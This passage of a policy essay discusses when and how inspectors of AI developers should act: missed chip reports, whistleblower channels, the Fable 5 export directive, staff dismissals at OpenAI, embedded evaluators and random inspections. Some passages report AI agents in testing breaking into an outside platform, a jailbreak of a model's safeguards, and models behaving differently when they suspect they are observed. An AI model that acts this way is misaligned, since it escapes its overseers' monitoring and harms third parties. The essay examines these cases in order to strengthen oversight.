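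Regulators could reduce this problem by making event-based reports periodic. Every quarter, each covered developer would either report its incidents and planned runs or sign a statement that it had none. Regulators could then see when a statement was missing, and a false signed statement would be easier to punish than an omission.

### One hundred missed reports a day

Suppose that 100,000 chips each owe one report a day, and that each fails to deliver it on 0.1% of days because of crashes, repairs or network faults. The inspecting body should then expect:

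100,000 × 0.001 = 100 missed reports a day

If the chips fail independently, the standard deviation, which measures the typical variation from day to day, is √(100,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 10. An alarm set at 150 would go off by chance on about two days in a million, or less than once in a thousand years.

But chips in the same building share network connections and power supplies. Suppose the 100,000 chips sit in 50 data centres of 2,000 each, and the only faults are network failures that cut off each site on 0.1% of days. The average is still 100 missed reports a day, but on about 95% of days no chip misses a report, and on most other days all 2,000 chips at one site do. The same alarm would go off about 18 times a year, even if every operator were honest.

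The alarm would also miss real thefts. If someone removed 20 chips from one site, the total would rise to about 120, well below 150. The inspecting body should therefore count missed reports by site. A site of 2,000 chips would normally miss about two reports a day, so 20 would stand out. If a whole site stops reporting, the inspecting body should open one inquiry into the site rather than one for each chip.

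Repeated misses are more informative than single ones. About 100 chips a day miss one report, but if failures are independent, a chip should miss three in a row only about once in 27 years across the whole fleet. In practice this will happen far more often, because a broken chip stays broken until someone replaces it. The operator can show that a chip is broken by producing it, which is impossible if the chip has been sold.

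With a grace period, investigators don't have to handle brief faults. Without one, the ten extra employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate would each face ten new cases a day from a fleet of 100,000 chips. The grace period should be days for small sites and hours for large ones, because its length should depend on how much computing the chips could do after they stop reporting. At 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation, a site of 2,000 chips would need about two weeks to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit a run. If all 100,000 chips stopped reporting together, they could reach it in seven hours. A two-week grace period would be tolerable for the small site, but would let the full fleet perform nearly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP unobserved.

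These rules assume that operators do not stage outages. An operator who knew the grace period could repeatedly cut the connection for slightly less than that period, so the inspecting body should also add up each site's silent hours over several months.

### Gaps that nobody can fill in later

Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record of what has happened to material or equipment since they last checked it. Seals and cameras provide that record, so inspectors do not have to remeasure everything on every visit.

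Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows that a gap in monitoring records can be impossible to repair. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency the recordings from cameras installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, some of them in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The cameras kept running, and Iran offered to hand over the recordings if the United States lifted its sanctions. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticised its lack of cooperation, Iran removed 27 of the cameras. The IAEA later concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and could not restore it. Inspectors could still weigh the uranium at declared plants, but they could not count centrifuges that Iran might have built during the gap and moved elsewhere, and new cameras would record only later activity.

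When a data centre stops reporting and later reconnects, the inspecting body can recount the chips but can't measure how many chip-hours were used during the gap. A secret training run in that time would produce a file small enough to fit on a few disks.

On-site equipment could keep recording during an outage and send its logs afterwards, so that a network fault would only delay the information. But an operator left in possession of those logs can refuse to hand them over, as happened with the Iranian recordings. Sending hashes off-site regularly, as in Cankaya's design, would at least protect the records made before the connection failed.

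An agreement could also specify in advance that the inspecting body will count chips with missing logs as if they had worked on an undeclared run for the whole gap. A site of 2,000 chips that lost three days of logs would have about 2 × 10²³ FLOP added to its unexplained compute. One such outage would hardly matter, but five in a quarter would use up the whole 10²⁴ FLOP allowance.

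## The case for acting on reports from people and other states

Supporters of acting on reports argue that employees can explain what a company was trying to achieve, while meters and signatures record only what its chips did. For example, a log can account for every chip-hour in a data centre without showing why the company ran a job, but the engineer who submitted the job usually knows.

Insiders' knowledge fills gaps that the other triggers leave. Under Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme, a small mislabelled project would probably escape the random sample, but everyone who works on it knows what they are building. If a developer worsened its training loss on purpose, as Kaplan fears, the engineer told to do it could explain what happened. The people who wired a hidden data centre and those who keep it cool also know that it exists.

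Reports can also concern violations of any size. An auditor whose measurements are off by 6% cannot investigate every 1% discrepancy, but an employee can report that a single safety test was skipped, even though skipping it uses no compute.

Employees may also foresee problems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times. OpenAI has since replayed the incident through its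 new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The employees' warning came much earlier but was much vaguer, since they presumably could not have named Hugging Face as a target.

The chance that somebody reports a violation grows with the number of people who know about it. If each of them independently has a 1% chance of coming forward, the chance of at least one report is about 10% when 10 people know, 63% when 100 know and 95% when 300 know. Real colleagues share loyalties, contracts and fears, so the true figures are probably lower. A developer could also limit knowledge of a run's purpose to a small group, and that group can shrink as AI agents take over more of the work. Anthropic says that Claude already drives more than a quarter of its research and development.

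### Channels and their standards of evidence

| Channel | Who can use it | What the report must show | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU qualified alert | The scientific panel, by majority | Reason to suspect a concrete risk to the EU as a whole, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | Any of the AI Office's investigative powers |
| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a developer | Inside knowledge of a possible breach or danger | A request for information, then perhaps an evaluation |
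| EU downstream complaint | Companies that build on the developer's model | A reasoned case, with evidence where possible | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Reasonable cause to believe that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | Protection from retaliation, and perhaps a lawsuit by the attorney general |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | States | Credible information about dangerous activity | An inspection of the site, if the Executive Council agrees |

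The qualified alert carries the most legal weight. The European Commission recruited the panel's 60 independent experts, most of them academics, for renewable 24-month terms, and each has signed a declaration of confidentiality. Under *Article 90* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, the panel must name the developer's point of contact, describe the facts and give its reasons. It may add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. A 2025 regulation, reproduced in Springflod's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, requires at least a simple majority of all members, or 31 of the 60, to agree. The panel can later correct, modify or withdraw the alert.

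The panel can use an alert to identify a model that belongs in the systemic-risk class but whose developer never notified the Commission. It can also issue an alert based on danger alone. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, because the panel doesn't have to show that the model has harmed anyone or that its developer has broken a rule.

The AI Act requires more evidence as the consequences grow. After an alert, the AI Office informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and may request documents under Article 91. An alert about a concrete risk is also among the grounds for evaluating the model under Article 92, so the office does not first have to find the developer's documents inadequate. To order measures that reduce a risk under Article 93, however, the office needs an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 also lets the office restrict, withdraw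 or recall a model. An alert does not lead to any of these steps automatically, because Article 90 permits the office to act but does not oblige it to.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes separate reporting channels for different groups. Engineers, contractors and compliance staff can use the whistleblower tool, a secure inbox where they can answer follow-up questions anonymously. Downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on another company's model, must sign their complaints and explain why they qualify. The form for the general public does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, so it can't be used to report an undeclared training run.

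The AI Office can treat a tip or a complaint as a reason to request documents under Article 91, but neither gives the office the direct route to an evaluation that an alert does. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower directive, which prohibits retaliation, to people who report breaches of the Act.

California's SB 53 protects a narrower group, employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out a technician who notices a hidden cluster. The law protects covered employees when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous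 internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53 helps a dismissed employee most by shifting the burden of proof to the developer. An employee who sues must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

Article X of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty covers whistleblowers, and the draft also lets states raise suspicions through challenge inspections. A state may learn of a secret data centre from an intercepted message or a recruited source, as has happened in nuclear cases, and be unable to reveal how it knows. Other governments would then have to take the accusation on trust. An inspection solves part of this problem because the inspectors collect evidence that every party can examine. The draft gives the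 host 24 hours' notice, in which an operator could delete a model or carry it away on a few disks but could hardly remove thousands of chips and their cabling.

### The Fable 5 directive

In June 2026 the US government acted on a report about an AI model, although there was no published standard for the evidence such a report needed. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as a public version of Mythos 5, a model the company had restricted because it was good at finding software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to stop people from using it for that purpose.

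Amazon's researchers then found a series of prompts that got past some of these safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). aicentral's *Investor and Informant* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials on the evening of 11 June. Officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

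At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Mondaq (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models and reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not restrict access to US citizens only, so it switched off both models for everyone.

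The two sides disagree about how serious the report was. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any trick. It argued that withdrawing models over such findings would halt nearly every new release in the industry.

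David Sacks, then advising the White House, replied that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had reported the jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The administration had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and by Sacks's account Amodei refused. According to Financial Express, officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the method. Anthropic disputed this and said the White House had never raised it with the company.

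On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. By then Legion, a legal technology company, had sued over the loss of access for its Canadian teams.

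Officials could have tested Amazon's report quickly, since an engineer can run the prompts on Fable 5 in an afternoon and then give the same task to rival models. The second test matters more, because if the rivals do equally well, withdrawing Fable 5 removes little danger. Officials may have run both tests, or had intelligence that made them unnecessary. But they published neither results nor a standard, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a false alarm.

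The best defence of the government's action is the need for speed. If the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities, every hour the model stayed online would have helped attackers, and a vote of 31 European experts might have taken weeks to arrange. A law could allow a short emergency suspension that lapses unless the government reproduces the finding and gives written reasons. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

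### How much a single report proves

Some reports are false, whether from an honest mistake, a grudge or a rival's interest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 developers are hiding a serious violation, and people report 12 of them, along with 49 of the 980 honest developers (5%). Only 12 of the 61 reports, about one in five, would be right. Those odds are high enough to justify a letter asking questions, but far too low to justify switching off a product that hundreds of millions of people can use.

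A second report with the same error rates, from an independent source, would raise the probability to about three in four, but independence is hard to establish. According to aicentral, at least five other companies contacted officials about Fable 5 on 11 and 12 June. Their reports gave officials good grounds for concern if each company had found a weakness itself, but added almost no evidence if the companies were repeating what they had heard from Amazon.

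Amazon's motives also drew suspicion. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon has committed $13 billion to Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets commercial milestones. Amazon's interests conflict. It sells models that compete with Anthropic's, and the directive did not affect those models, but it also hosts Anthropic's models and loses money as an investor when Anthropic's best product goes offline. It is also unclear whether Amazon volunteered the finding, because one source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

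Competitors are often best able to find a flaw, so a rule that ignored them would exclude good reports. Downstream complaints in the EU can also come from competitors, because a company that builds on a model may also sell one of its own. An inspecting body can require reporters to declare their interests, but it's better to rely on evidence that holds up regardless of who supplies it, such as a working jailbreak.

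An allegation about the past is harder to check because nobody can still observe the activity. An engineer who says that the company ran a forbidden training job in May can, however, tell inspectors which cluster, week and internal messages to examine. In Cankaya's design, the verifier could then test the records from that week instead of a random sample. Claims about intent also need support, from project plans, job tickets and separate interviews with colleagues. If the company has destroyed or never kept those records, a truthful report may stay unproven.

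### The OpenAI dismissals

A person who reports a developer can lose more than the regulator who reads the report. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

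According to the Wall Street Journal's account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the news site The Information published a story on 1 September about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that revealed less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's investigators suspected that the story had been leaked through Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had contracted to help analyse the break-in. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt denies being the source.

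Korbak says that OpenAI explained the dismissal only verbally and attributed it to how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni heard that the problem was too much contact with outside safety organisations, and took this as a hint at leaked secrets. Balesni had authorisation to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping AI reasoning readable, and says that the version Greenblatt received contained no company secrets. Wang says that OpenAI's stated reason was repeated access to an executive's email, and that Wang had asked the company to remove this access nearly a year earlier. By Wang's account, Wang opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

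OpenAI's research leaders replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' published letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes their statement that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved tool but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, saying it keeps employment matters private.

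Developers have secrets worth protecting. Even Anthropic, which has given METR's staff access much like an employee's, tells its own staff not to share model architectures with them. OpenAI may have had a good reason to dismiss all three, but their colleagues have to decide whether to speak without knowing what the reason was. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If that fear halved each person's chance of reporting, from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of hearing from at least one of 100 people would fall from 63% to 39%.

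Many AI researchers are willing to take a public position. Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, and Wang guesses that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading developers. But signing a petition with so many others is much safer than reporting one's own employer, so the estimate is little evidence of how many would report.

Whistleblower law may not help much in a case like this one. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company, but not reports to an outside evaluator. A researcher dismissed after speaking to METR would need to show that the company was really punishing them for an internal warning. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi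 Mowshowitz calls clear and good rules on this a key early test of whether the company intends to undo the damage.

The House Democrats' letter of 29 October went further and asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. It called the three "apparent whistleblowers". The word "apparent" is fair, because they say they were doing their jobs and none of them claims to have reported OpenAI to a regulator.

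### Named and anonymous reports

An inspecting body learns more from a signed report than from an anonymous one. It can check whether the author worked on the project, interview them, and penalise a deliberate lie. The developer can also answer the accusation more fully, because it knows what the accuser could have seen. These advantages explain why the EU requires a signature from downstream providers, which are companies with lawyers and a contract to rely on.

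An individual employee has far less protection. Anonymity makes it safer to report but also to lie, and a competitor could pose as an insider. The EU's inbox partly addresses this, because the AI Office can keep asking questions. An impostor may write one plausible letter but will struggle to keep answering questions about internal job names and the layout of a cluster. An anonymous report that survives such questioning and matches records the developer has already filed could reasonably justify a binding request for documents. A surprise visit should require a named witness or a second, independent source.

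Technical anonymity also has limits. If only six people knew about a run, the report's content narrows the suspects to those six, whatever software was used to send it. Employers can then search company accounts or, as OpenAI did, ask staff to unlock their phones. An inspecting body can make the source harder to guess by requesting records for twenty projects when it wants to see one, or by waiting for the next routine check.

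## Two cases against relying on triggers: permanent inspectors and voluntary review

Tips, missed reports and unexplained compute use alert the inspecting body only after something has happened. Some critics think that is too late and want inspectors inside the largest developers before there is anything to report. Others oppose forcing an inspection on a developer, whatever the trigger.

### Thirty inspectors at a missile factory

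The best-known precedent for permanent inspection is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that for thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory was still making a permitted missile with a first stage that looked much like the SS-20's, so neither side could rely on satellite photographs.

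The inspectors could check a truck without suspecting anything first. But they learned little else about the factory, because they worked at the gate and had no general right to enter the workshops. This worked for missiles, which are too big to leave except through the gate. A trained AI model fits on a few disks or can leave through a cable, so inspectors at the gate of a data centre could confirm only that the chips had stayed. They would have to work inside, with access to logs, code and staff, to find out what the chips were doing.

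Permanent inspection also takes a lot of people. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the worldwide ban, has about 100 inspectors. At thirty per site, they could cover three factories.

### METR at Anthropic

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down and proposed embedding outside evaluators to confirm that they had. On 15 October the company announced that six employees of METR were now embedded there. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic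 withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The six also do not share their work with other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

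Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and charges no fee for its evaluations, although developers give it model access and free tokens. In August METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Anthropic says that its evaluators must not hold a stake in the company or depend on it for money.

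Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to enter, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and developers still choose who reviews them. American national banks pay for their examiners, but through fees that the regulator sets.

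### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, on much narrower terms. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes them. Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a smaller task than the broad survey it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

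OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

OpenAI's restrictions on conversations with its resident inspectors could keep them from hearing what whistleblowers know. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. An engineer with something to report would therefore have to identify themselves to OpenAI,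 weeks after it dismissed three safety researchers over how they handled sensitive information. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These terms are still better than those for METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication (METR, 2026). But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is probably a resident inspector's main job.

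### What Anthropic's redactions removed

METR had already done a longer study at Anthropic, between 12 August and 29 October, under a separate agreement. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

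That last finding is good evidence for permanent inspection. No compute threshold or comparison of declared and observed chip-hours would have detected the change, because the company was getting more out of its compute without hiding any. Outsiders could have tracked the public models' test scores, but METR's estimate also used the scores of unreleased models. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

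The public can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which could redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. In a statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR concedes that the published report does not achieve "transparency about evidence". Readers have to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal for a question this important. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit the missing evidence together, so someone who saw all of it might reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

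Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risk that METR worries about. This argument is serious and will apply to nearly every important finding about how fast a developer is moving.

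Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which addressed a different question: the risk that AI agents inside four companies might misbehave. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Competitors gain less from learning how a company's agents misbehave than from learning how it trains them.

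The six resident evaluators have better terms than the autumn team, because Anthropic can redact only within its narrow categories. But the company says it can't make details of compute and training public, so much of the same evidence might be redacted again. A government inspector could avoid the problem by sending the full report to a regulator and a redacted one to the public. There is no such inspector, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

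Working alongside the people they inspect may also make inspectors less willing to criticise them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors with a badge and a desk end up at staff drinks on Friday night and almost become friends with the employees. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Replacing inspectors every year or two would weaken these friendships, but they would leave just as they came to understand the company. The OPCW, which limits its staff to seven years, already loses expertise this way.

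### Inspections by lottery

Random visits avoid some of these problems, because inspectors don't stay long enough to make friends. A request to inspect a particular site publicly signals suspicion of its owner, which is one reason states hesitate to make such requests. If a lottery picks the site, the visit implies no suspicion, so an honest company has no reason to take offence. The nuclear template already lets the IAEA make some of its routine inspections without notice, chosen by random sampling.

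Suppose an inspecting body watches 50 data centres and visits five at random each month. A company running a forbidden three-month training job at one of them would have a 73% chance (0.9³) of never being visited. If a visit always exposes the job, the company has a 27% chance of being caught. If the run is worth $100 million, and the company keeps that gain even when it is caught, the fine must exceed about $370 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. At the same odds, a fine capped at $1 million, like the one in California's SB 53, would deter only violations worth less than about $270,000.

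More visits raise the odds of catching a run but require more inspectors. To catch the three-month run with 90% probability, inspectors would have to visit 27 of the 50 sites every month. If each visit takes six people one week, that would take about 37 full-time inspectors, compared with seven for the lighter schedule and 300 for a resident team of six at every site. Each site must also go back into the draw right after a visit, or its owner would know that no inspection was coming in the following months.

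With five draws a month and one cheat among the 50 sites, about 59 of the year's 60 visits would go to honest operators and find nothing. Each would still interrupt work and show outsiders something confidential. Triggers spare honest companies most of this, which is the strongest argument for using them instead of a lottery.

Inspectors can also sample the model's behaviour at random, and there may be good reason to. Researchers at Transluce found in August that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, and tended to answer employees of AI developers more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. Chiodo concludes that auditors must sample a model when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects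 that random samples of ordinary use don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

Resident inspectors and those who make random visits both need scarce skills. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying six inspectors $3 million each would cost $18 million a year, less than Anthropic spent on compute every nine hours in the first half of 2026. The industry could easily afford this, but somebody would have to collect the money without making the inspectors dependent on the companies. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and few such people work outside the developers.

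### The case for voluntary review

The US government has taken the opposite position. Executive Order 14409 had already made reviews before release voluntary when, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

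The accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Trump called the accord morally binding. According to Calea Europeană's *Marile companii americane din domeniul AI au semnat la Casa Albă*, he argued that the models are very complex, that the companies understand they must supervise themselves, and that the country cannot slow down while it competes with China.

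Supporters of voluntary review can point out that Anthropic showed METR its training data and unreleased models without any law requiring it, and that OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. Voluntary terms can also change with the technology. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules for chemical weapons, written in 1997, still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. A statutory inspectorate might spend years enforcing procedures for a kind of training that developers no longer use.

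Opponents of compelled inspection also fear what governments would do with the power. An official who can send inspectors into any developer can delay a product, favour a competitor or punish a company that has criticised the government. The Fable 5 directive showed how quickly a government could shut down one company's models without a published standard. Plan A, the American–Chinese agreement proposed in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, would eventually go further by equipping chips with software that lets either government stop them at any time. An inspectorate could also come to serve the industry, particularly if its staff hoped to move to industry jobs that paid twenty times as much.

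CNA reports that evaluators often need what a developer considers its most valuable intellectual property to judge a risk. An inspecting body that collected such material from every developer would be an attractive target for thieves. In two security incidents this year, attackers stole a key METR had for using public models and later probed its public infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Inspections between rival states could expose even more sensitive material, because data centres may also run military and intelligence work.

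### Friedman on rivals who stop wanting the deal

Friedman's different objection, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, would hold even if inspectors were honest and never leaked anything. Monitoring can show whether a state has broken an observable rule, but it cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change.

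Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman thinks these concessions would make the deal attractive in Beijing and unacceptable in Washington. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. If no division of the benefits satisfies both sides, better monitoring will not produce one. Friedman also rejects the description of Plan A's checks as "trustless", because each state would still have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying.

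The plan's supporters concede much of this. Individual contributors to *AI 2040* give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and their analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman adds that the plan needs declarations and new equipment for about 99% of the world's AI compute in around three years, but much of the core verification work has not started or is behind schedule.

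Friedman supports some inspection. The essay recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections, managed access to declared civilian clusters, and concessions that either side can reverse.

The history of the INF Treaty fits Friedman's argument fairly well. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. But the resident inspectors had left in 2001, and during their thirteen years there neither side had to guess what was leaving the other's factory. A state may abandon a deal because it fears that its rival is secretly cheating, or because it wants an advantage that the deal forbids. Inspectors can relieve the fear but not the desire for advantage, so Friedman's objection is decisive only where that desire is the main danger, and in AI both motives seem likely.

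### Replies to the fear of abuse and leaks

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, responds to the fear of a surveillance state by comparing Plan A to the regulation of drugs such as Xanax. Pharmacies must enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and most people never notice the rules. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to the 95th. Chip factories are also easier to inspect than drug factories because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

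Alexander adds that mandatory checks on chips already exist. In January the Trump administration required chipmakers to identify their customers, certify the physical security of the buildings where the chips would go, and submit chips to an outside laboratory. These requirements, which hardly anyone called dystopian, were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China.

The comparison with medicine is a better reply to the charge of mass surveillance than to the charge of abuse. A drug inspector's pill count is of no use to a rival pharmacy, but an inspector who reads training code learns how to build the product. Alexander also admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on training new models that anyone can download, and drop the parts that spread it, such as the duty to publish algorithms.

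Voluntary review does not solve the leak problem either. An assessor the company invites learns the same secrets as one the law requires. Limits on access and publication protect the company, and a law could also impose those. Voluntary review does let the company choose the assessor, narrow the task and end the arrangement. The gap between Altman's promise in September and OpenAI's terms in November shows how a company can use that freedom. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

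Published triggers help protect companies from abuse of inspections. If inspectors may come only when a company crosses a stated threshold, leaves more than a stated amount of compute unexplained or is chosen by lottery, an official can't send them out of spite. With permanent inspectors, the only such protection is that every company above a certain size has them.

### What a resident inspector's finding sets off

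Choosing which developers get resident inspectors still requires a threshold. Those inspectors also see only the sites where they are stationed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore combine continuous remote monitoring with site visits. An anomaly, a state's request or, for the largest facilities, a routine schedule could prompt a visit.

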